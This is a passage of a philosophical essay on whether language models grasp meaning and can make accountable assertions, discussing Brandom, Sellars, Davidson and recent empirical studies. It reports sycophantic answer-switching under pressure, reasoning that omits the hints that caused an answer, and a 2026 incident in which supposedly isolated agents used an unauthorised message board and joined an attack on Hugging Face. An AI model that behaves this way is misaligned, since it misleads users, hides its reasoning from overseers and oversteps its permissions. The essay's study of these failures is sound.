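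Brandom also explains meaning by role, but for him the role is what a claim commits a speaker to and entitles her to say. In *Sapience without Sentience* (2026), Ryan Simonelli applies a theory of this kind to language models. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he takes having a concept to be mastering the inferential role of an expression, and he suggests that training on linguistic data is in principle enough for that mastery.

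Text could teach a network such a role. People write that someone has arthritis and go on to mention her swollen joints. They rarely write that she has arthritis and nothing wrong with her joints, and when they do, somebody often objects. A network trained to predict this text does better if it tracks what "arthritis" implies and excludes. Memorizing the text is not enough, because the network can store only a small part of it.

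Leighton asks in *Do LLMs Speak?* whether a model that answers a question with "The capital of France is Paris" has said something. The answer works like a claim in the conversation that follows. Current chatbots will go on to say that the French capital is on the Seine and deny that it is Lyon. If the user asks them to suppose that the government has moved to Lyon, they can work out which of these statements would have to change. Millière and Buckner note that some researchers attribute such performances to shallow pattern matching. But if a pattern covers what follows from a claim, what conflicts with it and what else to give up when it turns out to be false, it covers most of what Brandom means by the claim's content.

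Text alone cannot teach the step from seeing something red to saying so, which Sellars counted as part of using "red" with its full meaning. Simonelli's *How to Be a Hyper-Inferentialist* (2023) distinguishes strong inferentialism, which includes rules that connect perception with sentences, from hyper-inferentialism, which admits only rules that connect sentences with other sentences. If hyper-inferentialism is true, a model that learned from text alone need not be missing any part of what "red" means.

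Simonelli's argument is only about mastery. Even if he is right that a model has mastered the role of "arthritis" in the way that the anthropologist has mastered the rules of the dance, it remains open whether the model is bound by the rules for using the word.

Arai and Tsugawa go further and hold that feedback training helps supply norms. They think Brandom's theory fits language models well because it doesn't begin with words standing for things in the world, and because it explains content by public norms rather than by what is in a speaker's mind. They can therefore discuss what a model's sentences mean without deciding whether the model has intentions. They reject the rival theory, that a sentence's meaning is the conditions under which it is true, because it would imply that models produce meaningless language, which they find counterintuitive. This objection would not persuade Hattiangadi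 and Schoubye, who accept that models' outputs are meaningless.

The less convincing part of Arai and Tsugawa's proposal is a consensus theory of truth for models, which they base partly on feedback from people. Suppose most raters believed that whales are fish. They would prefer answers that agreed with them, the reward model would learn to score those answers highly, and the training would have worked as designed. If truth for a model were consensus, its answer that a whale is a fish would be true. Brandom denies that a claim is true because everyone agrees to it, so on his theory the raters would only have made the model share their mistake. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge significant tensions between his philosophy and how these models process language, and say that the matter needs further empirical work.

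### Whether feedback changes only the regularities

The article *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* also starts from Brandom but concludes that models do not understand language at all. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, defends and extends its argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Words get their content from practices of the kind that Brandom describes.
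2. Behaving as a rule requires is not the same as following the rule.
3. Training gives a model statistical associations between words, and feedback only adjusts them.
4. So a model's output fits the patterns of our reasoning, but the model doesn't respond to the norms behind them and does not understand what it produces.

Sambrotta thinks models differ from human speakers in kind, so a model can come ever closer to our practice without entering it, though he allows that future developments may narrow the gap. He also rejects the compromise view that models make "proto-assertions", as children do when they begin to talk. Children at that stage partly grasp the norms of inference, but he thinks models don't grasp them at all, because they respond to a different sort of norm, about which words occur together.

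The third step applies better to the prediction stage than to feedback. "Red" and "Orange" are both natural ways to continue a conversation about the colour of a basketball. The rater picks "Orange" because basketballs are orange, so her ranking reflects a standard that word frequencies don't supply. Sambrotta treats several methods of fine-tuning together, but one of them, Q-LoRA, reduces the memory that fine-tuning requires and doesn't determine who corrects the model or why. He needs to show that a model trained on such rankings learns something other than the standard behind them.

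If raters tend to mark down answers that contradict them, a model can raise its score by agreeing with people, and it may learn to agree with a user who says that basketballs are red. It would then have learned a regularity about approval instead of a norm about colour. Similarly, a boy whose father smiles at any confident answer may learn to sound confident. To find out what he has learned, we could ask him about a case where the correct answer differs from the one that wins approval, such as the colour of a red ball that his father has called orange. We can test a model in the same way, and its answers would show whether the third step is true of that model, which we can't tell just from the fact that its training used feedback.

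The objection to models also applies to the child with the orange ball. At first, her mother's correction changes only the child's tendency to say "Red", and a neurologist could describe that change as a shift in the strength of connections in the child's brain. The child begins with no idea of a norm, and Sellars thought every speaker must begin that way. If correction could only replace one regularity with another, no child would learn a norm either.

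Sambrotta would answer that the mother does more than sort the child's remarks into good and bad ones. She treats the child as having committed herself to something and as answerable for it, so she is bringing the child into a practice from the start. The rater ranks text and does not think that the model owes her anything. This difference in attitude is real, but it is harder to see how it could determine whether the learner acquires a norm or only a regularity, because the mother adopts her attitude before the child can answer for anything. Someone could take the same attitude to a parrot without teaching it a norm.

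So the attitude can't be enough, and the difference between the child and the parrot must include what the child becomes able to do. She starts to say what follows from a remark, to object when someone else misuses a word, and to take back what she said. We can then ask how many of these a model can do. Sambrotta says that output alone cannot establish understanding, because understanding depends on having a standing in a practice. But people decide whether a child has that standing by talking to her.

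### Brandom on how to build a speaker

Brandom relies on conversation more than Sambrotta does. In his 2007 lecture he accepts Alan Turing's test as a test for thought. If nobody can tell something apart from human speakers in a conversation of any length on any topic, he sees no point in denying that it is really talking. He notes that a computer simulation of a forest fire is not a fire, and that anyone who says simulated thinking is nonetheless real thinking has a lot to prove. But he doesn't think the test depends on thinking being a kind of computing. He asks what abilities a speaker needs, and whether something could acquire them step by step.

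An ability breaks down by algorithm if someone could put it together, by following a fixed procedure, from simpler abilities that she could have without it. Long division breaks down in this way into multiplication and subtraction, which a pupil can learn first. Brandom takes the central claim of artificial intelligence to be that talking breaks down into abilities that something could have without being able to talk. He doubts it for the following reason:

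1. Speakers must be able to adjust their other beliefs when they learn something new.
2. Any change in one thing changes some facts about everything else, so they must ignore almost all of these facts and attend to the few that matter.
3. Only a creature with language can attend to many of these facts, and no creature can ignore what it could not attend to.
4. So there is no reason to expect that a procedure could build this ability out of abilities that creatures without language have.

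Brandom illustrates the second step with a joke of Fodor's. Every particle in the universe is a "fridgeon" whenever Fodor's refrigerator is on. When the refrigerator starts, the floor under your feet consists of fridgeons, and you are right not to wonder whether it will still hold you. An animal without language isn't ignoring this change, because it could not think of it. Brandom says he has no "knock-down argument", only the best candidate he can find. The move to the last step looks weak, since a combination of abilities can often do what none of them can do separately.

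He also sees that the argument may prove too much, because infants, and at some point our ancestors, have gone from not speaking to speaking. He answers that training offers another route. Practice teaches people to catch a ball, although nobody can list in advance the abilities that take them from practising to catching. We can only find out by trying whether a given course of training will produce a given ability in a given kind of creature. If we apply this to language models, nobody could have known by reasoning alone whether predicting words and adjusting to feedback would produce a speaker.

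A model is an awkward case for Brandom's distinction, because it gets its abilities through training but exercises them by algorithm. Each step in producing a word is simple arithmetic that a pocket calculator can do. If a trained model can talk, then talking does break down into abilities that non-speakers have, and engineers used training to find a procedure that none of them could have written by hand. Brandom would have to say either that the model is not really talking or that his argument against such a breakdown was mistaken. He accepts the Turing test, so the first answer becomes harder to give as conversations with models get longer and more varied.

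Eleven years later, in the interview with Frápolli and Wischin, he described the difficulty in terms of inferences that new information can undermine. If a ferry leaves at nine and takes half an hour, you can conclude that you will be on the island by ten. That conclusion no longer follows if you learn that fog has closed the harbour, but it still follows if you learn that the ferry has a new coat of paint. He called this the biggest technical challenge for machines and was unsure whether neural networks were suited to it, saying that it "remains to be seen". Chatbots now handle cases like the ferry easily, but a few good answers do not settle his doubt, which was about reasoning in general, where anything might turn out to matter.

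Brandom distinguished two things that machines might do. They might join our practice and use expressions that we have made meaningful, or a group of them might give content to their own messages without our help. He ruled out neither but thought the first was easier, and said that computers are already "second-class members of our discursive community".

Every child, like a model, joins a practice whose words others have already made meaningful, so joining late can't be what makes a model's words borrowed. Unlike models, people have started such a practice. A group of text-trained models talking among themselves would not show that machines can start one, because they would begin with our words. But this difference doesn't show much about an individual person, since nobody alive today started the practice of speaking either.

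### Reasons as well as rewards

A learner can infer from a score, at most, that one answer was better than another. Parents often give reasons as well. A boy who learns not to pull the dog's tail because his mother frowns may go on to pull its ears. If she tells him that it hurts the dog, he can work out that he should leave its ears alone too, and that he may pull the tail of a toy dog.

Training on written principles uses sentences like the mother's. A judging model reads a principle and two answers, and a competent judge would reverse its verdict if developers replaced the principle with its opposite, so its judgement depends on the principle's content. This resembles what Sellars meant by following a rule rather than merely fitting one. But the model must already understand the principle, and it can only have got that understanding from earlier training that did not involve following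 principles, much as Sellars's child is trained before she can follow rules.

A judging model does something like a trainer's job, since it corrects another model. But when Sellars's child becomes a trainer, she can also decide that her parents were wrong about something. Developers give a judging model its principles, and its verdicts take effect only while the developers choose to use them.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains the thinking behind many of its instructions. Whether an explanation works as a reason depends on what the model does with it. A model can learn to repeat an explanation because similar ones often follow such questions, without changing its other answers. Many people can also recite a reason that has no effect on what they do. The toy dog example suggests a test. Suppose a model has learned a rule and the reason for it. If it follows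 the rule where the reason applies, and drops it where the reason plainly doesn't, even though the rule's wording still covers the case, then it has learned more than which answers earn approval.

If a model passed many tests like this, it would be hard to say that it merely conforms to a pattern without saying the same of the boy. Sambrotta could still say that the boy is bound by his reason and the model is not, because his mother can blame him for pulling the dog's tail when he knows it hurts. That objection depends on whether anyone can hold a model to the reasons it gives, not on what training teaches it.

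## Whether a model can be held to what it says

Defenders of the participation reply can accept that models know our norms as well as we do and still argue that models are not accountable to them.

### A position that no behaviour can earn

Fenoglio states this view most strictly. His three conditions are that only people enforce correctness, that only people answer for the results, and that a model's output has standing only if people take it up. Suppose a model drafts a patient's notes and gets the dose of a drug wrong. If nobody reads the draft, it has no standing. If a nurse reads it and crosses out the dose, it counts as a claim that she considered and rejected. If she gives the dose, she and the hospital answer for it. The dose is wrong in each case, but on Fenoglio's view the model has not made a mistake, because it never committed itself to anything. He objects to the word "hallucination"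 for the same reason. He thinks it implies a fault inside the machine, when the trouble is that people expect a kind of backing the output never had.

Some experiments suggest that models can report a little about their own internal states, though unreliably. Fenoglio replies that a system could describe its own workings accurately without having to defend the description to anyone. He thinks standing is a position rather than an ability, just as a lawyer who reasons better than any judge is still not a judge until somebody appoints her.

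Still, governments do appoint lawyers, and they consider how candidates reason when deciding whom to appoint. Fenoglio says he rules out only that a machine "could cross the line from its own side". So a model cannot gain standing just by behaving well, though its good behaviour might give people a reason to confer it.

### Vouching for a machine

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, apply the same idea to what people may believe. They take from Brandom the view that asserting something is an action the speaker is responsible for. They add the common view that machines are not responsible for what they do, and conclude that machines cannot assert anything. On their view, a program's report that a scan shows a tumour gives a doctor reason to believe it only if some person is responsible for the report.

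They also have their own explanation of why machines are not responsible. They argue that to hold someone responsible, we must be able to conceive of her feeling remorse and of punishing her. We tell remorse from annoyance at the consequences by a person's face and voice, and we could not do this with something that looked like a filing cabinet. They accept that this explanation is controversial and say that any other reason for denying responsibility to machines would support their argument equally well.

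Sparrow and Flenady do not deny that people can learn from machines. Someone who knows that Brandom's parrot squawks "That's red!" only at red things can infer that something red is nearby, as she could from a light sensor. But she, not the machine, makes the inference, so she is responsible for it. If she is wrong, pointing to the machine's output may excuse her but does not justify her belief.

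This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the person who answers for the output can be the user. A fisherman who has checked his barometer against the weather for twenty years doesn't need anyone else to vouch for it. Cases in which nobody can check the output are harder, because people may end up holding someone responsible for a claim that she never made and could not have verified.

Sparrow and Flenady also conclude that AI outputs, like the parrot's squawks, have no conceptual content. This doesn't follow so easily. The doctor can vouch for the report only if it says something definite, and she is not free to decide what, since she would be misreading it if she took "tumour" to mean a fracture. Sparrow and Flenady add that ChatGPT can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop when a light turns red. That argument was stronger when chatbots only produced text, but developers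 now connect models to tools, so their outputs can set off actions. *Denotation Without Answerability* more plausibly holds that once a user uses a model's sentence in ordinary talk, people can check it against the world and find it true or false, whether or not the model is a speaker.

### In the game without playing it

Pete Wolfendale, an independent philosopher who also follows Brandom, is more generous to models. According to *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"*, which summarises one of his posts, he grants that current models have no beliefs, no intentions and no stable view of the world. But he compares their output to rumours, which people can understand, question and trace to their sources even when no single author meant them. He also thinks that models may pick up some content from human language in the way that people who have never observed a black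 hole can talk about one by relying on experts. He adds that people often talk lazily or gossip too, but that they differ from models because others can ask them for reasons and their views may change as a result.

Wolfendale, in *Computation and its Connotations*, a review of Leif Weatherby's book *Language Machines*, describes a parrot's squawks as "options for moves". The parrot has claimed nothing, but its record may entitle someone else to make the claim. Unlike the parrot, language models pick up what follows from something's being red, but they also pick up looser associations. For example, "that's strange" and "that's queer", used literally, have much the same consequences, but the second brings other topics to mind. Wolfendale suggests that training models to reason in steps may help them separate what a sentence implies from what it only suggests. He sees this as movement from "pre-cognitive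 to cognitive", so he thinks a model could come closer to playing the game by getting better at it, which Fenoglio denies.

Leighton defends a modest kind of participation. He asks whether a system can take up what someone says, repair a misunderstanding and adjust to a correction. In his example, a user asks what Paris is known for, and the model mentions the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. When she says she meant Paris, Texas, it apologises and describes the Texan town. Leighton calls such a model norm-sensitive, because it tracks norms and adjusts to them. He denies that it is norm-responsible, which would require it to recognise the norms as binding on it and its claims as its own.

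Leighton's main evidence is that a model can lose a correction when the conversation ends. A model that has accepted that Australia's capital is Canberra may answer Sydney again in the next conversation. He thinks stored memories do not solve this, because a system can retrieve an earlier statement without treating it as a commitment it must keep or explain giving up.

Leighton says that his analysis concerns current systems, but he also says that the gap is "not an engineering deficiency that better training will overcome". His evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Engineers might build a model that kept to its corrections and explained its changes of mind. Leighton could still say that it lacked self-awareness, but he could no longer point to the repeated mistake as evidence.

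### Whether people could confer the standing

The participation reply has its own difficulty. On Brandom's account, Ann is committed to her claim about the whale because others treat her as committed. Fenoglio also describes standing as something people confer. But many people already argue with chatbots, ask them for sources and stop relying on them when the answers are bad, much as Ben did with Ann. It seems they could give models standing just by continuing to do this.

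But treating something as answerable can be a mistake. In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy tried a sow for killing a child and sentenced her to hang. The trial did not make the sow answerable, because she could not understand the charge or respond to it. Other people's treatment can give someone a standing only if that person can respond to the treatment in the right way.

Brandom's later work makes this a requirement of mutual recognition, which Sparrow and Flenady explain with one of his examples. Whether someone counts as a good chess player depends on whether she is recognised as one by people whose judgement of chess she recognises in turn. A model would therefore have to treat its users as entitled to correct it, and hold them to what they say, which Brandom calls keeping score.

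Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models cannot perform speech acts because doing so requires understanding other minds, which is a matter of understanding causes, and models cannot learn causal relations. Brandom's scorekeeping seems to require less. To keep score of Ann, Ben has to work out what follows from her claim, both given her beliefs and given his own. He can do this without a theory of what causes what in her head. Tiehen's claim that models cannot learn causal relations is also partly about what training can produce, so it needs evidence about trained models.

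Another possible requirement is that the speaker cares about the penalty. Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". Ann minds if Ben stops believing her, but nothing seems to go badly for a model when a user stops believing it. If a model has nothing to lose, it is hard to see how anyone could penalise it.

Brandom does not think concepts require feeling, and the example of companies suggests that accountability may not either. A company can break a contract, pay damages and change its conduct without feeling remorse. Some of its staff may feel remorse, but a court can order the company to pay without finding out whether they do. The company can answer for its word because it has money to lose, records of its promises and employees who can make sure it keeps them. A chatbot has no money of its own, and people decide what records it has and whether it changes. If these are the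 obstacles to holding a chatbot to its word, future institutions could remove some of them.

### When someone objects

A scorekeeper also has to assess challenges. If someone tells Ann that she is wrong, she should ask whether he has any reason to say so before she gives up her claim. Experiments can show what models do in this situation.

Fanous and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, put questions about mathematics and medicine to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They then argued for a wrong answer when the model had been right, and for the right answer when it had been wrong. The models changed their answers in 58.2 per cent of cases, moving to the correct answer in 43.5 per cent and to an incorrect one in 14.7 per cent. Objections that cited a source were the most likely to move them to an incorrect answer.

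The larger figure is only partly good news, since a model that always gave way would correct every mistake but also abandon every right answer. The effect of citations is easier to defend, because a citation looks like a reason and a false one might also fool a sensible person. But a scorekeeper should not drop a correct answer only because someone has contradicted it.

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models*, Kumaran and colleagues (2025) had models answer a question and then gave them advice, sometimes showing them their first answer and sometimes hiding it. Models that could see their answer became more confident in it and less willing to change it. The models also gave too much weight to advice that disagreed with them, compared with advice that agreed.

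So a model's earlier answer can constrain its later ones, somewhat as a commitment does, but only while that answer remains in the model's context. Developers have since replaced the models used in these experiments, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. The method is still useful because it distinguishes a model that responds to reasons from one that responds to pressure.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

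When people hold a model to its reasons, it matters whether those reasons had anything to do with its answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent.

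However, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that when clues were too complicated to use without working through them in writing, the models' reasoning almost always revealed them. Written reasoning therefore seems least reliable about influences that a model can follow without much reasoning.

People leave out causes too. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the psychologists asked why, no shopper mentioned the position.

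For Brandom, a shopper who says that she chose a pair for its knit has committed herself to a claim about the knit, whatever caused the choice. If someone moves the pair to the left and she now rejects it, they can ask her to explain why. Chen and colleagues' models were inconsistent in a similar way. A model gave reasons for the answer it reached with a hint. If those reasons were good, they were just as good without the hint, but the model had answered differently then. The shopper who is asked to explain is the person who made the choice, whereas it is less clear who or what should explain the difference between a model's two answers.

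### One claim, made twice

Suppose a ferry company puts a chatbot on its website. On Monday, Ann asks whether she can take her bicycle on the nine o'clock ferry, and it says yes. She objects that the timetable bans bicycles before ten. The chatbot apologises and withdraws its answer. On Tuesday, Ben opens a new conversation, asks the same question and gets the same wrong answer. He buys a ticket, and the crew turn him away at the pier.

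If the commitment lies with the conversation, nothing is inconsistent. Monday's conversation contains a claim and its withdrawal, and Tuesday's contains a claim that nobody challenged. This fits the finding that earlier answers constrain a model only while they are in its context. But Ben can't demand anything from a finished conversation. Brandom's penalty for an undefended claim is that others stop relying on the speaker, which is useless if the speaker is a conversation that ended before they learned not to rely on it.

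If the commitment lies with the model, the same model has said yes, taken it back and said yes again. It may also be telling one customer that bicycles can travel while telling another that they cannot. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) measured a similar inconsistency in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, separately, whether the second was bigger than the first. Some models systematically gave the same answer to both questions and justified each answer. GPT-4o mini did so on 13 per cent of question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned first, on only 0.04 per cent.

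Brandom allows that speakers can have incompatible commitments, but he expects them to give one up. The model withdrew its answer when Ann corrected it, but only in her conversation. To make the withdrawal last, the company's engineers would have to retrain the model, change its instructions or give it a record of past corrections. Until they do, Ben can learn that the model is unreliable about ferries only in the way he could learn that a barometer is unreliable.

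The company that deploys a model can be held to what the model says. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada, whose chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, after his grandmother died, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's rules did not allow this. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 800 Canadian dollars.

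In the ferry case, the company is the best candidate to be held to what the chatbot said, because it put the chatbot on its website to speak to customers about its services, and it can compensate Ben and correct the error. It is a worse candidate if Ben asks the chatbot whether whales are fish, since nobody thinks the company has taken a position on whales. If he runs a freely available model on his own computer, there may be no company to answer for what it tells him. Leighton divides responsibility among those who develop a model, those who deploy it and those who rely on it, and the shares must depend on the kind of claim.

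The Air Canada case also shows that what a sentence means is a separate question from who is responsible for it. The tribunal could hold the airline to the chatbot's statement only because the statement already meant that passengers could apply after travelling. Nobody at the airline had chosen the statement, as someone chooses the words on a road sign, and it contradicted the airline's own rules. Its meaning came from how people use English, and the airline was bound by it without having intended it.

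### Models among themselves

Fenoglio also applies his conditions to models that exchange messages with one another. He holds that an exchange no person reads or acts on can have effects, but has no meaning until someone interprets it. Two recent cases give reason to doubt this claim.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, placed copies of a model in groups of 24 to 200 and repeatedly paired them at random. Each member of a pair chose a name from the same list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they did not. Each copy could see only its own recent rounds, and the researchers did not tell it that it belonged to a group. The groups still settled on shared names. A small minority that always chose another name could sometimes overturn the convention, though the size required varied greatly between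 models.

Fenoglio says these conventions count as norms only if people take them up at some stage. The experiment suggests a better reason to doubt that they are norms. In Haugeland's story, creatures without language acquire norms by censuring one another. In the experiment, the researchers' scoring rule supplied the penalty, and nothing required one copy of the model to treat another's choice as incorrect. If copies did begin to correct one another and accept correction, they would have norms on Haugeland's account, whether or not any person was watching.

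In the second case, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

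In discussing the incident, Fenoglio distinguishes control from accountability. The models acted faster than people could supervise them, but people had set the goal, the permissions and the boundaries, and human institutions had to answer for the breach. He is convincing about accountability but less so about meaning, because his claim implies that the messages meant nothing until investigators read them. It is more natural to say that the investigators found out what the messages already meant, as Brandom's linguist does when she interprets a group of speakers. That would not show that the agents held one another to commitments. The agents were also using a language that people had made, so their messages could already have had meaning and still have borrowed it from human language.

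### What people pick up from models

Models now influence how people speak, which counts against the participation reply's claim that they only copy the products of human practice. In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura and colleagues (2024, revised in 2025) analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. They found that the use of words ChatGPT favours, including "delve", "meticulous" and "swift", rose abruptly after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with a chatbot's help, but the rise also appeared in conversational podcasts.

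Influence of this kind does not make a model a participant in linguistic practice. A popular television series can also change how often people use a word, and nobody holds the series to what it says. The influence also leaves the standard for using words unchanged, since people who say "delve" more often have not changed what counts as delving.

The standard itself could change if people began to defer to models about what words apply to. The woman who cannot tell elms from beeches might ask a chatbot, instead of a botanist, which trees are beeches. At first she would still be deferring to botanists indirectly, because the chatbot's answer would depend on what they had written. But if botanists also came to rely on chatbots, and developers trained new models on the resulting text, there might be nobody left to defer to who could tell the trees apart by looking at them.

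## Whether a model shares a world with the people it talks to

A botanist and a colleague standing beside her can look at the same tree and disagree about what it is. Davidson thought that nobody could think without having been in situations like this, and he applied the same requirement to machines in *Turing's Test* (1990) and a companion essay, *Representation and Interpretation*.

### Words on a screen

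Turing had an interrogator compare a computer's typed answers with a person's. Davidson leaves out the person because he wants to know whether the machine thinks, not how well it imitates someone. The interrogator now has to find out whether the machine means anything by its sentences, and Davidson says the only way to do that is to find out what it means by them.

Suppose the answers are in good English, fit the questions and show knowledge of the world. Davidson agrees that this can't be an accident and that somebody's thinking must be responsible, but the thinking might be the programmer's. She knows about dogs, and she could have given the machine rules for putting words together without giving it any connection to dogs. The interrogator would then be right to read the sentences as meaningful, but their content would be derived, like the road sign's, and the machine would have meant nothing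 by them.

The interrogator needs to know how the machine's words connect with things. When we talk to a person, we can assume she learned her words in the usual way, around the things they stand for, or we can watch what she responds to. An interrogator who sees only a screen can do neither. Davidson therefore wants the machine in the interrogator's view, where the two can respond to the same things and to each other.

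Even then, the interrogator may need time. A computer with a camera might produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog walks in, only because an engineer set it up to. Davidson compared it with a man who has met only "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs. When this man first sees a dog and says "That's a dog", he is wrong, because his word applies to cogs. We could find his mistake only by knowing his past, since nothing in his present behaviour reveals it. We can usually guess a person's past, but we have to watch a machine until it has a past we know about. Davidson denied that Swampman had thoughts because Swampman had no history, but a machine could acquire one. He saw no reason in principle why an artefact couldn't think, provided it had learned from interacting with things and was physically enough like us for us to interpret it.

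He admits that it is unclear what kind of history is necessary, and his statements differ in strictness. In one place, he says that a thought about squid must be one that "somehow traces back causally to appropriate samples". A model trained on the writings of marine biologists might meet that condition. Elsewhere he says that nobody understands a language without many connections between her words and her experiences, and such connections are much harder to get from text.

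*Davidson on Turing* (2005) accepts that John's concept of Bob consists partly in John's causal connection with Bob, but argues that this view misled Davidson about Turing's test. One could support this objection with the example of prime numbers. A machine that has had no causal contact with dogs may be unable to think about them, but nobody has causal contact with prime numbers, so why couldn't the machine think about those?

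Davidson would reply, as he did about the dog at the oak, that having one thought requires having many others. He imagines a computer that stores the departure time of an Alitalia flight from Turin to London. It doesn't know when the flight leaves, because it doesn't know what a flight is, or even that Tuesday is a day of the week. This is a good argument against a computer that only stores a timetable, but a weaker one against a current chatbot, which can explain flights and Tuesdays at length. Davidson's case against chatbots therefore has to rest mainly on their connection with the things they talk about.

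Perhaps researchers could find that connection by looking inside the machine. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson's interpreter, who can use only behaviour, with the philosopher David Lewis's interpreter, who can use any physical fact, including facts about inner mechanisms. Davidson doubted that a program could reveal its own meaning, because it specifies what to do with symbols but not what they stand for. Lewis's interpreter could reply that she also knows what the machine has been exposed to.

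### A model that has only text

In Davidson's kitchen, the boy and his mother both respond to the table, and each responds to the other's response. Suppose instead that Ann is typing to a model that was trained on text alone and receives only text. She writes that a boat with a red hull is coming in. The model can respond to her remark, and to her correction if it takes the boat for a ferry, but the boat affects the model only through what she writes. If she has mistaken a buoy for a boat, the model can't notice unless something else she types reveals the mistake. The model responds to Ann's response to the boat but has no response of its own to the boat, so the two have no object in common.

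The exception is text. If Ann pastes in a poem and asks which line breaks the metre, she and the model both have the poem in front of them, and either can point out a line the other has missed.

The Czech philosopher Petr Koťátko (2025), in *Struktura, intence a automatismy řeči*, uses a case of this sort. In his version of Davidson's example, Mrs Malaprop points to a line of verse in a drawing room and calls it "a nice derangement of epitaphs". He suggests how a language model could respond as well as a sympathetic listener would:

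1. It registers that "derangement" and "epitaphs" are very unlikely words in a conversation about a poem.
2. It finds words that would be likely there.
3. It chooses the ones most similar to hers, "arrangement" and "epithets".
4. It replies to the repaired sentence, perhaps by asking which epithet she finds most effective.

The model would reach what Davidson called a passing theory, and Koťátko describes every step without mentioning intentions. He also uses a practical joke to argue that Davidson relied too heavily on intentions. Karel confuses "epigrams" with "epitaphs", so Pavel tells him that Martial wrote excellent epigrams, hoping Karel will start talking about epitaphs and embarrass himself. For Davidson, a remark means what its speaker intends it to be taken to mean, if the hearer takes it that way. Pavel wants Karel to take the remark to be about epitaphs, yet it is plainly about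 epigrams. Koťátko thinks a system trained to win approval could play the same joke, using a record of how Karel responds to the word.

Koťátko adds that much human small talk is also habitual, with one sentence prompting the next. He predicts that once people routinely question AI systems and argue with their answers, it will seem absurd to deny that the systems make assertions, because "assertion" is an everyday word whose meaning we don't defer to experts about.

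He describes steps a model could follow but doesn't test one, though current chatbots easily handle slips like Mrs Malaprop's. The steps concern only one side of the triangle, the response to a partner's words. He doesn't discuss triangulation, and his example is a line of verse, which a text-only model can take as input. If Mrs Malaprop had pointed to a tree and got its name wrong, the model would have had only the wrong name to work from.

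Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, takes a different argument from Davidson. The philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi holds that a language model, because it has no senses, builds a representation of a self-contained world of its own. Denson replies with the argument that Davidson used in 1974 against the idea that different peoples might live in different worlds:

1. To say that speakers have a different world is to say that we could not translate their language into ours.
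2. If we could translate none of it, we would have no reason to think it was a language.
3. If we can translate most of it, we must agree with them about most things, and we can recognise disagreements only against that background.

People understand most of what models write, and they notice the errors because the rest makes sense. Denson concludes that models' sentences are about the same world as ours because of the beliefs of the people who wrote the training text. He describes those people as the model's external senses. He doesn't put models on a par with people, because a model's connection with the world is indirect.

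This is a good argument against separate worlds, but it doesn't meet the requirement in *Turing's Test*. There Davidson allowed that a machine could produce intelligible sentences about dogs without meaning anything by them. Denson himself says that we interpret models without crediting them with beliefs, whereas Davidson's interpreter starts from what a speaker holds true. Denson has shown that a model's sentences belong to our world, but that also follows if the model borrows the reference of its words. He hasn't shown that the model shares our world as a speaker does.

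### What people blind from birth know about colour

People who have been blind from birth learn about colour largely from what others say, so they are the closest human comparison to a model that has only text. The psychologist Marina Bedny and her colleagues have studied how much they learn.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny compared 20 blind adults with two groups of sighted adults. Participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed on everything except colour. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest of the three sorted features to describe. The researchers concluded that blind people infer much of what animals look like from what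 kind of animal they are and where they live. For example, they tend to think of a bat as textured like a mammal and shaped like a bird.

Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to be the same colour than two cars. They also made similar inferences about the colours of invented objects and gave similar explanations. In another study by Bedny's group, blind people's judgements about verbs for looking, such as "peek" and "stare", matched those of sighted people.

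These results help the parity argument. Blind people plainly mean something by "yellow" and can reason about why things have the colours they do, so never having seen yellow doesn't show that a model can't mean anything by the word. Blind people learned much more through talk than which things are which colour. A chatbot is unlikely to miss the fact about bananas, since such facts are common in text, so the invented objects would be a better test of whether it has learned how colour works.

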